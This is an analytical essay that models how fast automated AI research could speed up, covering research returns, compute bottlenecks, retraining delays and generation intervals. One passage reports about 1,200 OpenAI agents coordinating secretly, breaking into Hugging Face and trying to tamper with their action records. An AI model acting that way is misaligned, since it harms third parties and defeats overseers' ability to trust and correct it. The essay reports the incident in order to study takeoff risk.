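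The average over 16 points may also understate the current gain per point, which Cunningham and colleagues expect is rising. At 15% per point, five points would double productivity. Anthropic employees' own estimates doubled within a few months in 2026, so the loop could be near the threshold if the newest model is within about five points of the earlier one. But those estimates were informal poll answers and cover only labor, while much of a company's research effort consists of experiments.

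### Whether experiments hold the loop back

In a pure software loop, the stock of chips for experiments does not grow. Ho and Whitfill show that this reduces *r* to (1 − *s*) × *r* if labor and experimental compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, as Cotra also assumed, where *s* is the experiments' share of the total.

Ho and Whitfill base *s* on OpenAI's 2024 spending, reasoning that a company spends more on whatever contributes more. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing power, which makes *s* 59%. They get about 75% when they count only research staff, include payment in shares and use a broader measure of research spending. They settle on two thirds, which cuts every estimate of *r* to a third of its size and puts all the central estimates below 1.

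The 17-month calculation ignores this correction. The table applies it to the same starting values, again with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| Share of research effort that depends on experimental compute | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.76 times | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 28% | 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
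| 50% | 0.69 | 1.24 times | 25 months | about 9 years |
| 67% | 0.46 | 1.46 times | 92 months | more than 23 years |

The later doublings depend heavily on this share, but the first few depend more on the initial jump, which the table leaves out. If the experiments' share is two thirds, the formula that Davidson and Houlden use still gives a jump of about sixfold. Even in the bottom row, the first three doublings would therefore take roughly three and a half months, compared with 13.5 months at the recent pace. All nine would take almost four years, slightly longer than without any automation or slowdown.

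Davidson and Houlden also reduce *r* because experimental compute stops growing, but only from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the training run of a leading model. As companies bought more chips, these training runs grew too, so the number of such experiments a company could run did not rise, yet software still improved. If past progress did not depend on running more of these experiments, keeping their number constant should slow progress less than the budget shares suggest.

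But if large experiments are indispensable, labor may be unable to replace them. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute labor for experimental compute. Ho and Whitfill report that labor substitutes for compute if experiments can stay small, but that if experiments have to grow along with the leading training runs, labor and compute are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. In that case, no value of *r* produces a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

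Even a strict limit leaves room for a large temporary speed-up. Economists describe such limits with a number, ρ (rho), which is more negative when one input is harder to replace with another. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times faster. If labor and computing power carry equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 for a ρ of −0.2 but only 4 for −0.5 and 2 for −1. Once effort reaches the maximum, progress slows again as ideas get harder to find.

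Nobody has measured ρ well. A commenter told Davidson that the ratio of labor to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude without either one halting progress, which would be odd if ρ were strongly negative. Davidson agreed and moved towards values closer to zero. He added that the argument is weaker if the scarce input is large experiments rather than computing power in general.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson had offered another reply, which is that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can do more of both. This helps if experiments can stay the same size while models improve. But as Chan and colleagues point out, it doesn't help in the case that worries Whitfill and Wu, where experiments have to imitate training runs that become more efficient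 at the same rate. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and automated researchers might get better at it. How far they can take this is probably the most important open question about the loop. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover, though testing ideas at full scale would take resources that few organizations have.

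### Data, stubborn tasks and parallel work

Whether better software leads to more capable AI depends partly on data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. In math and coding, developers have partly got around these problems through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be tested. AI research suits this method fairly well because an AI agent can make a change and see whether training goes faster. Biology suits it less because results may have to come from slow, noisy experiments.

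How much this limits the loop depends on where past software gains came from. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think companies can benefit only once from filtering training text, but they expect AI to help build the practice tasks that models use in later training. If so, the loop produces some of its own data, and data will hold back some abilities more than others. A company's software efficiency could then accelerate while its models improved slowly at work that is hard to check.

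Tasks that AI can't do weaken the loop through Amdahl's law, applied to computing power instead of working time. If AI can improve only one of two training processes that each use half of the computing power, the total computing power needed can fall by at most half, or one software doubling. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls until someone improves the other process. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses the chips at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

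Chan and colleagues answer this worry with a 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek. It concludes that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth even when some tasks resist automation, because several weak loops can add up. Better AI improves software, and it also brings in revenue to buy more chips, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues explain the condition using a matrix whose entries measure how strongly each stock, such as software, chips or data, speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. This only partly answers the worry for the next few years, because new factories take years to build and the software loop would have to run without them in the meantime. There is also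 little evidence about which research tasks will be automated last.

The growth equation is least reliable when many researchers work in parallel. It sets no limit on how much a company can do at once, which implies that enough researchers could finish any amount of research in five minutes. Economists have checked the equation against inputs that grow by a few percent a year, while full automation would multiply them by hundreds. Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which research effort and existing software quality each depend on the other to be productive, so a sudden increase in researchers achieves little until the software has caught up. Ho and Whitfill think this solves the problem of instant progress but makes the equation harder to estimate.

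One experiment suggests that returns to more AI labor can run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which programmers compete for the fastest time. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but gained almost nothing more once spending on a run reached a few thousand dollars. Improvements by people cost more at first, around $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. This was a single, heavily optimized task, and better agents may get further. For now, the result is a reason to doubt that millions of copies of today's models would be nearly as productive as millions of researchers.

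### Why past data may mislead

Most of what researchers know about *r* comes from years when companies were also buying many more chips, and this probably makes the estimates too high. Some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), give large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs. A study that credits such gains entirely to researchers will overstate what they could do with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the available computing power. But they also suggest that researchers may have looked for large-scale methods because their companies kept buying chips. With a fixed stock, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

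Other errors push the estimates down. Most estimates omit improvements made after the base training run, which have been important since 2024. Counting only the researchers in one field or company can also lower *r*. Language models borrowed ideas from computer vision, and companies borrow from universities, where the number of researchers probably grows more slowly. If those researchers were counted, effort would have grown more slowly for the same progress, so *r* would be higher. The equation also treats a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one.

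Davidson and Houlden try to correct for errors in both directions. They begin with an estimate that, in computer vision, the computing power needed for training halved 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the base training run | 4 |
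| Experimental compute no longer grows | 3 |
| No larger stock of chips on which to find new easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Software progress before full automation uses up ideas | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but the result depends on all of them. The doubling in the second row rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the final value of *r* would be about 0.6. With the doubling, *r* would still be only roughly 0.5 if experimental compute cut it by two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill calculate, instead of by a quarter. An estimate this sensitive can't show whether progress would accelerate or fade after full automation. An initial jump in pace is easier to defend, because it requires only that extra research labor contribute a good deal. Strict limits on computing power could still hold that jump to about twofold.

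Better data on company spending would narrow the range. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research budgets they spend on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers. The best public figure for spending on experiments comes from one company's 2024 budget, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much any company spends on running AI researchers.

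## From pace of progress to time between generations: retraining and other delays

The growth equation gives doubling times, not the time between models. In the 17-month calculation, the last four software doublings together take just over three months, about as long as companies now need for a single training run. A run that finished at the ninth doubling would have started around the fifth, so the resulting model would rely on methods only a sixteenth as efficient as those its developers had discovered by the time it finished.

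The equation allows this because every improvement in it takes effect at once. Some improvements work this way, such as a method of running a model with less compute. But a better training method doesn't improve existing models. Developers have to train a new model with it, and until they finish, their AI researchers are no more capable than before. The time between generations therefore depends both on how fast developers find new software and on how fast they can turn it into new models.

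### Run lengths and intervals today

Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson also uses three months and puts the gap between releases of leading models at one to two years. On those figures, training takes an eighth to a quarter of the cycle.

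However, the time between releases is not the same as the time between generations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "a new generation of intelligence", but that description doesn't specify how many software doublings separate it from its predecessor. The baseline here is therefore the earlier figure of 13.5 months for a step of three doublings, which falls within Davidson's range. That figure may already be too long for the fastest company. If software progress at Anthropic is now twice as fast as the baseline assumes, in line with METR's estimate for progress as a whole, the same three doublings take just under seven months.

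Epoch AI finds that the time leading language models spend in training has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that this growth should stop once runs last about nine months, because beyond that length, a company that wants the best possible model by a certain date does better to wait and start with better methods and chips. On the present trend, training runs would reach that limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

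### Using software gains to shorten training

Davidson asks whether retraining would prevent an acceleration or only delay it. He calls his work a rough research note and warns that he is less confident in its methods and conclusions. Its two versions of the analysis give quite different answers.

In the theoretical version, each development cycle consists of improving the software and then training a new model. Ignoring training, Davidson estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Once he includes training, doubling the overall pace means halving the time both steps take. The five doublings halve research time, but they don't shorten training, because developers have used them to make the model more capable.

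When software efficiency doubles, developers normally train a better model with the same amount of computation. To shorten training, they could instead train an equally good model with half the computation, which takes half as long on the same chips. Because this uses one more doubling, the pace of progress doubles every six software doublings instead of every five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

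For example, suppose a cycle consists of nine months of research and three months of training. After five doublings, research takes 4.5 months and training still takes three, so the cycle shrinks from 12 months to 7.5. The sixth doubling cuts training to six weeks and the cycle to six months. If developers had used the sixth doubling for capability too, training would still take three months, and the cycle could not be shorter than that however fast research became.

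Retraining adds one to the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress, which affects the fastest forecasts most. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two. In the 17-month calculation, it would raise the number from 2.6 to 3.6, an increase of nearly 40%.

### Starting with a long training run

Davidson's spreadsheets start from a more abrupt situation, in which a company has just used a 100-day training run to produce the first AI that can do all AI research. Software is already doubling every month, about ten times as fast as when he wrote. One spreadsheet assumes that every improvement takes effect at once and that all computing power goes to research. The other splits computing power equally between research and further training.

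This further training adds to a running total, in which each unit of computing power counts for more as methods improve. The AI researchers' productivity rises in proportion to this total. At first the total grows slowly, because it still consists mostly of the original 100 days of less efficient training. It reaches only 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days and 2.5 times after 100 days, then rises quickly.

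Both spreadsheets run until capability becomes infinite. Davidson uses this as a convenient endpoint and expects real progress to reach some limit earlier.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Time without retraining | Time with a 30-day first run | Time with a 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | not given | 10 months |
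| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

A 100-day first run makes the explosion last roughly three times as long, and a 30-day run makes it last about twice as long. Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have become shorter by the time it starts, or developers gain a lot from post-training and from running models more cheaply. The spreadsheets include neither of those gains.

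The slowdown in the spreadsheets is much larger than the 20% in the theoretical version because the spreadsheets start with long training runs. In the theoretical version, developers gradually shorten training as progress speeds up, so their runs are already short by the time software improves ten times as fast. In the spreadsheets, software is improving ten times as fast while training still takes as long as it does today. The spreadsheets are therefore a better guide if full automation comes suddenly, and the theoretical version is better if it comes gradually.

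Epoch's reasoning about the longest worthwhile run helps to judge which starting point is more realistic. If a company needs a model by a fixed date, a run of *T* years provides *T* years of computing, but it uses methods and chips that are *T* years old by the end. If their combined efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g*, the value of the run is proportional to

*T* × e^(−*gT*)

which is highest when *T* = 1 ÷ *g*. With Epoch's central figures, software efficiency triples each year and chips deliver 1.35 times as much per dollar, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. The longest worthwhile run is then 0.71 years, which matches Epoch's own result of 8.6 months. The other rows below apply the same formula to faster software progress.

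| Time per software doubling | Longest worthwhile training run |
|---|---|
| 7.6 months (Epoch's central figure) | 8.6 months |
| 4.5 months | 5.6 months |
| 1.5 months | 2.1 months |
| 1 month | 1.4 months |

When software doubles every month, as at the start of Davidson's spreadsheets, a training run longer than about six weeks is a waste. A company would probably have shortened its runs already by then, unless the acceleration had taken it by surprise. This makes the 30-day results more plausible than the 100-day ones. The formula assumes that developers can't adopt new methods halfway through a run. If they can, long runs are more worthwhile, but they also delay improvements less.

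Davidson's exact numbers deserve little weight. His table shows the training total growing 13-fold in 200 days, while his text gives 100-fold. Some of the slowdown may also come from research sharing chips with training, rather than waiting for it to finish, because research gets only half the computing power in the spreadsheet with retraining. The conclusion that retraining delays an acceleration without preventing it, as long as developers can keep shortening their training runs, seems more robust.

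### Progress in steps

The spreadsheets can't supply a generation interval, because training in them never stops and no model is ever finished. Ord has capability rise in steps instead. If A_n is the AI's capability after *n* trips around the feedback loop, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where f(A_n) is the gain from the next trip, which depends on how capable the AI already is. A separate number, T_n, is the generation time, or how long the *n*th trip takes. The *n*th improved system arrives after T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n. Ord's generation time is the same as the generation interval if each trip achieves exactly one capability step.

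The ordinary growth equation leaves out T_n. It treats the loop as infinitely many trips that each take no time, which is why the 17-month calculation implies infinite progress within 19 months. In Ord's model, progress can't become infinite by any date if the generation time is fixed, because only a finite number of trips fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Even if every trip added the square of the AI's current capability, growth would be doubly exponential, but capability would still be finite on every date.

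However large the gains from each generation, capability can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If generations take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into a year. If they take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (12 divided by the number of the generation), they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after Zeno's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. The only other requirement is that capability eventually passes every finite level, which can happen even if each gain is smaller than the last.

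Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do research on faster chips and run on the chips they develop. They take two years to double chip speed, after which they think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year. Speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires every part of the work, including building the factories, to speed up along with the AI systems. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time.

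That minimum is an interval floor. Ord describes the course that progress might take if there is one:

- **Phase 0:** People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speeds. The growth rate itself rises.
- **Phase 2:** The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher and now constant rate.
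- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

These phases assume a constant capability step, meaning that each trip multiplies capability by the same factor. Models would then arrive closer and closer together during phase 1, and at a constant, short interval during phase 2. If each trip multiplied capability by more than the one before, the interval would still stop shrinking at the floor, but the capability steps between models would keep growing.

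How low the floor is matters more than whether there is one, but the model doesn't include an estimate of it. A floor of six months would leave time to study each AI model, while a floor of one week would be little help. Ord warns that progress can be dangerous even without explosive growth. If automation made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

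The phases would also be hard to recognize from capability data alone. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would clearly be accelerating, but Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without capability reaching infinity. He thinks data on how quickly and how far companies can reduce their generation times would be useful additional evidence.

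### Adding a delay to the growth equation

Modelers can also keep a smooth growth curve and add a delay, so that the pace of progress today depends on how capable AI was some months ago. Ord mentions this option, and Mikhail Burtsev develops it in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). Burtsev's delay, τ (tau), is the time it takes for an improvement in AI's research ability to make later research more productive. It includes training the next model, evaluating it and putting it to work. In his main scenarios, he sets τ at half a year, a value he considers plausible but has not measured.

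Whether improvements build on one another depends on a ratio that Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number:

R = χ × *a* ÷ σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that makes it through evaluation and into the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a bigger one, much as it does when the returns to research effort are above 1. The delay does not appear in the formula. A long delay therefore can't stop an acceleration, which agrees with Davidson's theoretical result, but it does limit how fast the acceleration can be. However much research a company does, the effect of a small improvement can't grow faster than the rate

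ln(R) ÷ τ

The effect can multiply by at most R in each period of length τ. If R is 2 and the delay τ is six months, the effect can at most double every six months. More chips or more researchers would bring growth closer to this limit but not past it. Cutting the delay to three months would let the effect double every three months.

The delay τ limits how fast the pace of research can compound, but it does not set a minimum time between two levels of capability. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI goes from his threshold for human-level general intelligence to his threshold for superintelligence in 0.45 years, slightly less than the delay. Earlier improvements had already made research fast enough to cover that distance before any improvement made after the first threshold could take effect. Burtsev chose both thresholds for illustration, so the 0.45 years is not a forecast. Still, a developer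 who expects at least one full cycle of learning between the two levels could be wrong.

Companies can also release models at intervals shorter than the delay by overlapping their training runs. A company that started a three-month run every month would finish a model every month, each using methods that were three months old. With a fixed stock of chips, though, each run would get only a third of the computing power. Alignment researchers would have more models to examine, but each would be less capable than a model from a single large run.

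### What could lower the floor

Developers can avoid some retraining. Davidson says that better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model take effect immediately, and that fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a little further training, might too. Heavier post-training takes longer, and Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how far it can replace new base models.

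Ord is skeptical about the shortest loops, such as an AI agent repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold. Agents could do this, but he expects the gains to run out quickly unless something else about the model also improves. This suggests uneven progress, in which each new base model allows a series of quick improvements that get smaller until developers train another one. These improvements count as a generation only if they add up to a full capability step, which heavy reinforcement learning may well achieve but a better prompt probably won't.

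More efficient inference, meaning that a trained model needs less computing power to run, also speeds up research without a new training run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Automated research depends on the computing power used to run models, so more efficient inference lets a company run more AI researchers at once. Efficiency gains alone eventually stop helping, because the tasks AI can't do become the bottleneck.

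Cheaper inference brings the next generation closer without giving alignment researchers a new model to learn from. They may still see new failures, because many copies of a model can behave differently from one. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Testing a single agent could not have revealed that kind of coordination.

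The remaining option is to shorten training itself, as in Davidson's sixth doubling, and the savings may be large. The AI company Magic claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to have matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading openly available model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. On the same chips, a gain of that size would cut a 90-day run to less than two days. This is the company's own claim about base models, and it doesn't show that the same methods would work as well in the largest runs.

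Companies have mostly not used efficiency gains to shorten training. On Epoch's figures, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while training runs got 1.4 times longer, so developers used the gains to build more capable models and trained for longer as well. Magic similarly followed its result with a run about ten times larger. This could change if software progress sped up, because long runs would go out of date sooner. But the slowdown in Davidson's theoretical version is so small because it assumes developers will shorten training smoothly as they go, and past behavior gives little support to that assumption.

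Developers could also put more of their chips into each run. Epoch AI separately estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. If OpenAI had used all of its research and development computing power for the final runs, it could in principle have finished them in about five weeks, but its other research would have had to stop until they were done.

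### What could hold the floor up

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) calculates how large a run can be if it has to finish in three months. With the methods of the time, chips start to lose a lot of time moving data once the run exceeds about 10^28 operations, and a run of more than about 10^31 is impossible. A shorter deadline would lower these limits. The first run in Davidson's spreadsheets uses 10^29 operations, which is already past the point where efficiency begins to fall. Processing more examples at once, or building models with fewer and wider layers, could raise the limits considerably if these changes work at that scale.

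Reducing computation avoids part of this problem, since the company can finish sooner without more chips. Davidson still notes that his extra doubling halves the training time only if developers can spread the work over enough chips. If they can't, retraining could slow progress much more than he calculates.

Developers also need time before a run starts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who says companies run experiments first because they want to be sure the algorithms are right before they commit to a long and expensive training run. The article gives xAI's Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens otherwise. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors.

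If runs became much shorter and cheaper, a failed one would waste less time and money, and developers could skip some of this preparation. Other experiments are harder to shorten. Researchers may have to wait two months to find out whether a training method stays stable for that long, or a week to find out whether an agent stays reliable over a week-long task, unless they learn to predict the results from shorter tests.

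The finished model also has to go through evaluation, which can slow progress in two ways in Burtsev's model. Slow checks lengthen the delay, while checks that reject many of the AI's contributions reduce χ, the share of the gains that reaches the next system. Slower checks alone can't end the acceleration, but a low enough χ can, because it brings R below 1. Burtsev expects human review, capacity for experiments and secure places to run AI-written code to become bottlenecks as AI produces more research.

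A check of fixed length also takes up a larger share of the cycle as everything else speeds up. Four weeks of testing is about 7% of a 13.5-month cycle. If research and training together took two weeks, the same tests would take up two thirds of the cycle. Developers would then have a strong incentive to cut the tests or run them alongside the next round of research.

Security checks have already made at least one release date uncertain. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects news about OpenAI's models, quotes an August 2026 press report saying that the launch of GPT-6 Astra depended on clearing new safeguards. OpenAI's leaders would not estimate how long this might take. But the same report says Astra can already take an experimental idea, implement it in OpenAI's code, run the experiment and return the results. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use such systems internally. A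 delayed public release therefore doesn't lengthen the feedback loop unless the company also restricts its own researchers' use of the model. Outside alignment researchers may even lose time, because they get access later while work on the next generation continues.

The limits on moving data between chips are technical, but companies partly choose how much time they spend on evaluation and security. They could spend less under pressure from competitors, or more if a government required it. Ord considers possible restrictions that include pauses at set levels of capability and limits on how much capability may increase per month. A pause would give researchers more time with a particular model, but developers could make a larger jump afterwards using ideas they collected during the pause. A monthly limit would slow the approach to very capable systems, but developers could still choose between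 many small steps and a few large ones.

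## A worked estimate of generation intervals

Combining a doubling time, a step size and a minimum training time gives an estimate of generation intervals. The estimate is illustrative rather than a forecast, because some of the inputs are conventions and others are little better than guesses.

Suppose that AI has just taken over all AI research at a company. The endpoint is nine software doublings away, so by then developers could reach today's capability with about a five-hundredth of the computing power. Each generation spans three doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent rate, and the company gets no more chips. To begin with, suppose also that full automation brings no sudden jump in speed and that every improvement takes effect at once.

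If each doubling takes *q* times as long as the last, then

*q* = 2^(−β × (*r* − 1))

The first generation takes 4.5 × (1 + *q* + *q*²) months, and every later generation takes *q*³ times as long as the one before it.

| Case | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | the same | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 40.5 months |
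| Central | 1.39 | 0.76 times | 10.5 months | 4.6 months | 2.0 months | 17 months |
| Fading | 0.73 | 1.21 times | 16.5 months | 29 months | 52 months | 98 months |

The central case uses the averages that Chan and colleagues took from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. The fading case keeps the same β of 1.01 but takes *r* from the bottom of one of Ho and Whitfill's three 90% intervals. This case isn't extreme, because the central *r* would fall to the same value if experimental compute supplied a little under half of research effort, and Ho and Whitfill think it supplies two thirds.

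The label "central" also overstates how plausible the middle row is, because that row assumes a λ of 1.40, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. With a λ of 0.6 and the same *r*, the three generations take about 12, 8.5 and 6 months, so the third lasts three times as long as in the table. Here *r* is a ratio, but Ord uses the letter for 1 + λ − β. Both measures equal 1.39 in the central case, but Ord's drops to 1.17 when λ is 0.6, so it reflects a slowdown that the ratio does not.

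The first generation is only three months shorter or longer than in the steady case. A company that had just finished its first generation would struggle to tell which row it was in, especially if it measured capability with noisy benchmarks. Ord similarly argues that the behavior of feedback loops in general depends on very small differences near the dividing line, while measurements of AI capability are rough.

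### Larger steps under a floor

In the central case, the third generation takes two months, but training runs can currently take three months or more. Suppose that after the sixth doubling no generation can take less than three months. Suppose also that research speed stays fixed until the company has trained its next model.

After six doublings, the next one takes about 0.87 months. Three months of research at that speed produces about 3.5 doublings, so the third generation is slightly larger than planned. Its models speed up research further, to about ten days per doubling. The next three months therefore produce about nine doublings, as many as originally separated the starting point from the endpoint. The next model researchers study would be built with software almost 500 times as efficient as the software behind the previous one.

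Together, these two generations cover about 12.4 doublings in six months. Without the floor, those doublings would take about three and a half months and span roughly four generations of three doublings each. The floor therefore gives alignment researchers more time but fewer models to study.

Fixing the research speed is a cautious assumption, because some improvements, such as more efficient ways of running a model, help immediately. If research kept speeding up smoothly during the first three months under the floor, that step would be about 6.5 doublings instead of 3.5.

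But the sequence can't continue for long. One more generation at the floor would produce about 100 doublings, while Davidson and Houlden's guesses about the limits of software leave room for only about 27 to 47. The growth in step size is plausible for a generation or two, but the equation isn't a useful guide after that.

### Which choices matter most

The next table starts from the central case and changes one choice at a time.

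| Change | Steps, in doublings | Intervals, in months | Time to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 3 | 10.5, 4.6, 2.0 | 17.2 months |
| Smaller steps | nine steps of 1 | from 4.5 down to 0.5 | 17.2 months |
| Larger steps | 4.5, 4.5 | 13.3, 3.9 | 17.2 months |
| Endpoint at 6 doublings | 3, 3 | 10.5, 4.6 | 15.1 months |
| Endpoint at 12 doublings | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 10.5, 4.6, 2.0, 0.9 | 18.1 months |
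| Initial speed-up of 2 times | 3, 3, 3 | 5.3, 2.3, 1.0 | 8.6 months |
| Initial speed-up of 8 times | 3, 3, 3 | 1.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 2.1 months |
| Floor of 3 months | 3, 3, 3.5 | 10.5, 4.6, 3.0 | 18.1 months |
| Floor of 6 months | 3, 3, 7 | 10.5, 6.0, 6.0 | 22.5 months |

The initial speed-up has the largest effect on the time to the endpoint, followed by *r*, which determines whether the loop later accelerates or fades. With an eightfold initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden's median, even the fading case reaches the endpoint in about 12 months, sooner than the central case does without that speed-up. Something like the twofold row may already be happening, since Cotra estimates that software progress at Anthropic is two to three times as fast as before.

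Step size changes the number of generations but not the total time, as long as improvements take effect immediately. If research speeds up only when a new model arrives, larger steps also increase the total time. With no floor, the nine doublings then take 17 months in steps of one doubling, 22 months in steps of three, and 40.5 months in a single step. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to release small improvements to its own AI researchers as often as it can.

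The endpoint makes little difference in the central case because the last doublings are quick, but in the fading case six doublings take about 46 months and twelve take almost 16 years.

A floor adds at most about five months in the table, but it increases step size much more if there is also an initial speed-up. With an eightfold speed-up and a three-month floor, the central case has a first step of about 5 doublings and a second of about 23. Only one new model would arrive before the one that passes the endpoint. In the fading case, the first step is just as large, but the next three doublings take 4.7 months, so the floor no longer matters. The largest jump then comes right after AI takes over the research, when alignment researchers have had the least time to prepare.

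### Comparison with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a similar acceleration month by month. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, through four main models. For each, it gives a multiplier for how much faster algorithms improve than they would without AI assistance.

| Model | When it appears | Multiplier on algorithmic progress |
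|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | late 2025 | 1.5 in early 2026, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 at first, 10 in June, 25 in August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 |

The intervals don't shrink steadily. Agent-2 comes about a year after Agent-1, Agent-3 two months later, and Agent-4 after another six. Multiplying each interval by its multiplier gives a rough estimate of how long the same progress would take at the human pace, which is 18 to 24 months for Agent-2, about 6 months for Agent-3, and almost five years for Agent-4. At 4.5 months per doubling, Agent-2 represents four or five doublings, Agent-3 a little over one, and Agent-4 about 13.

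These steps are probably too large, because the multiplier is relative to what people could have achieved from the same starting point. In the scenario's own example, if people halve a training cost every year, a multiplier of 100 would at first halve it every 3.65 days, but this might happen only 5 to 10 times before progress hit its limits. Still, comparing the steps shows large differences in size that the model names don't indicate.

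In *AI 2027*, the multiplier rises from 4 to 50 in six months. The central case with a fourfold initial speed-up would do so in a little over four months, so the scenario is not especially aggressive by comparison. The scenario also has no three-month floor. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, and by June 2027 the company prefers almost continuous reinforcement learning to new giant training runs, so outside researchers would struggle to tell when one generation ended and the next began.

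*AI 2027* says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", since most of the team expected events to move more slowly.

The first results supported that caution. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but the paper gives that figure less weight because almost half of those predictions concerned computing power. If the 65% pace continued, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in chips and staff taken into account, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

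The team then moved its forecasts earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were also extrapolating how much AI speeds up coding, and their dates had become slightly earlier again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

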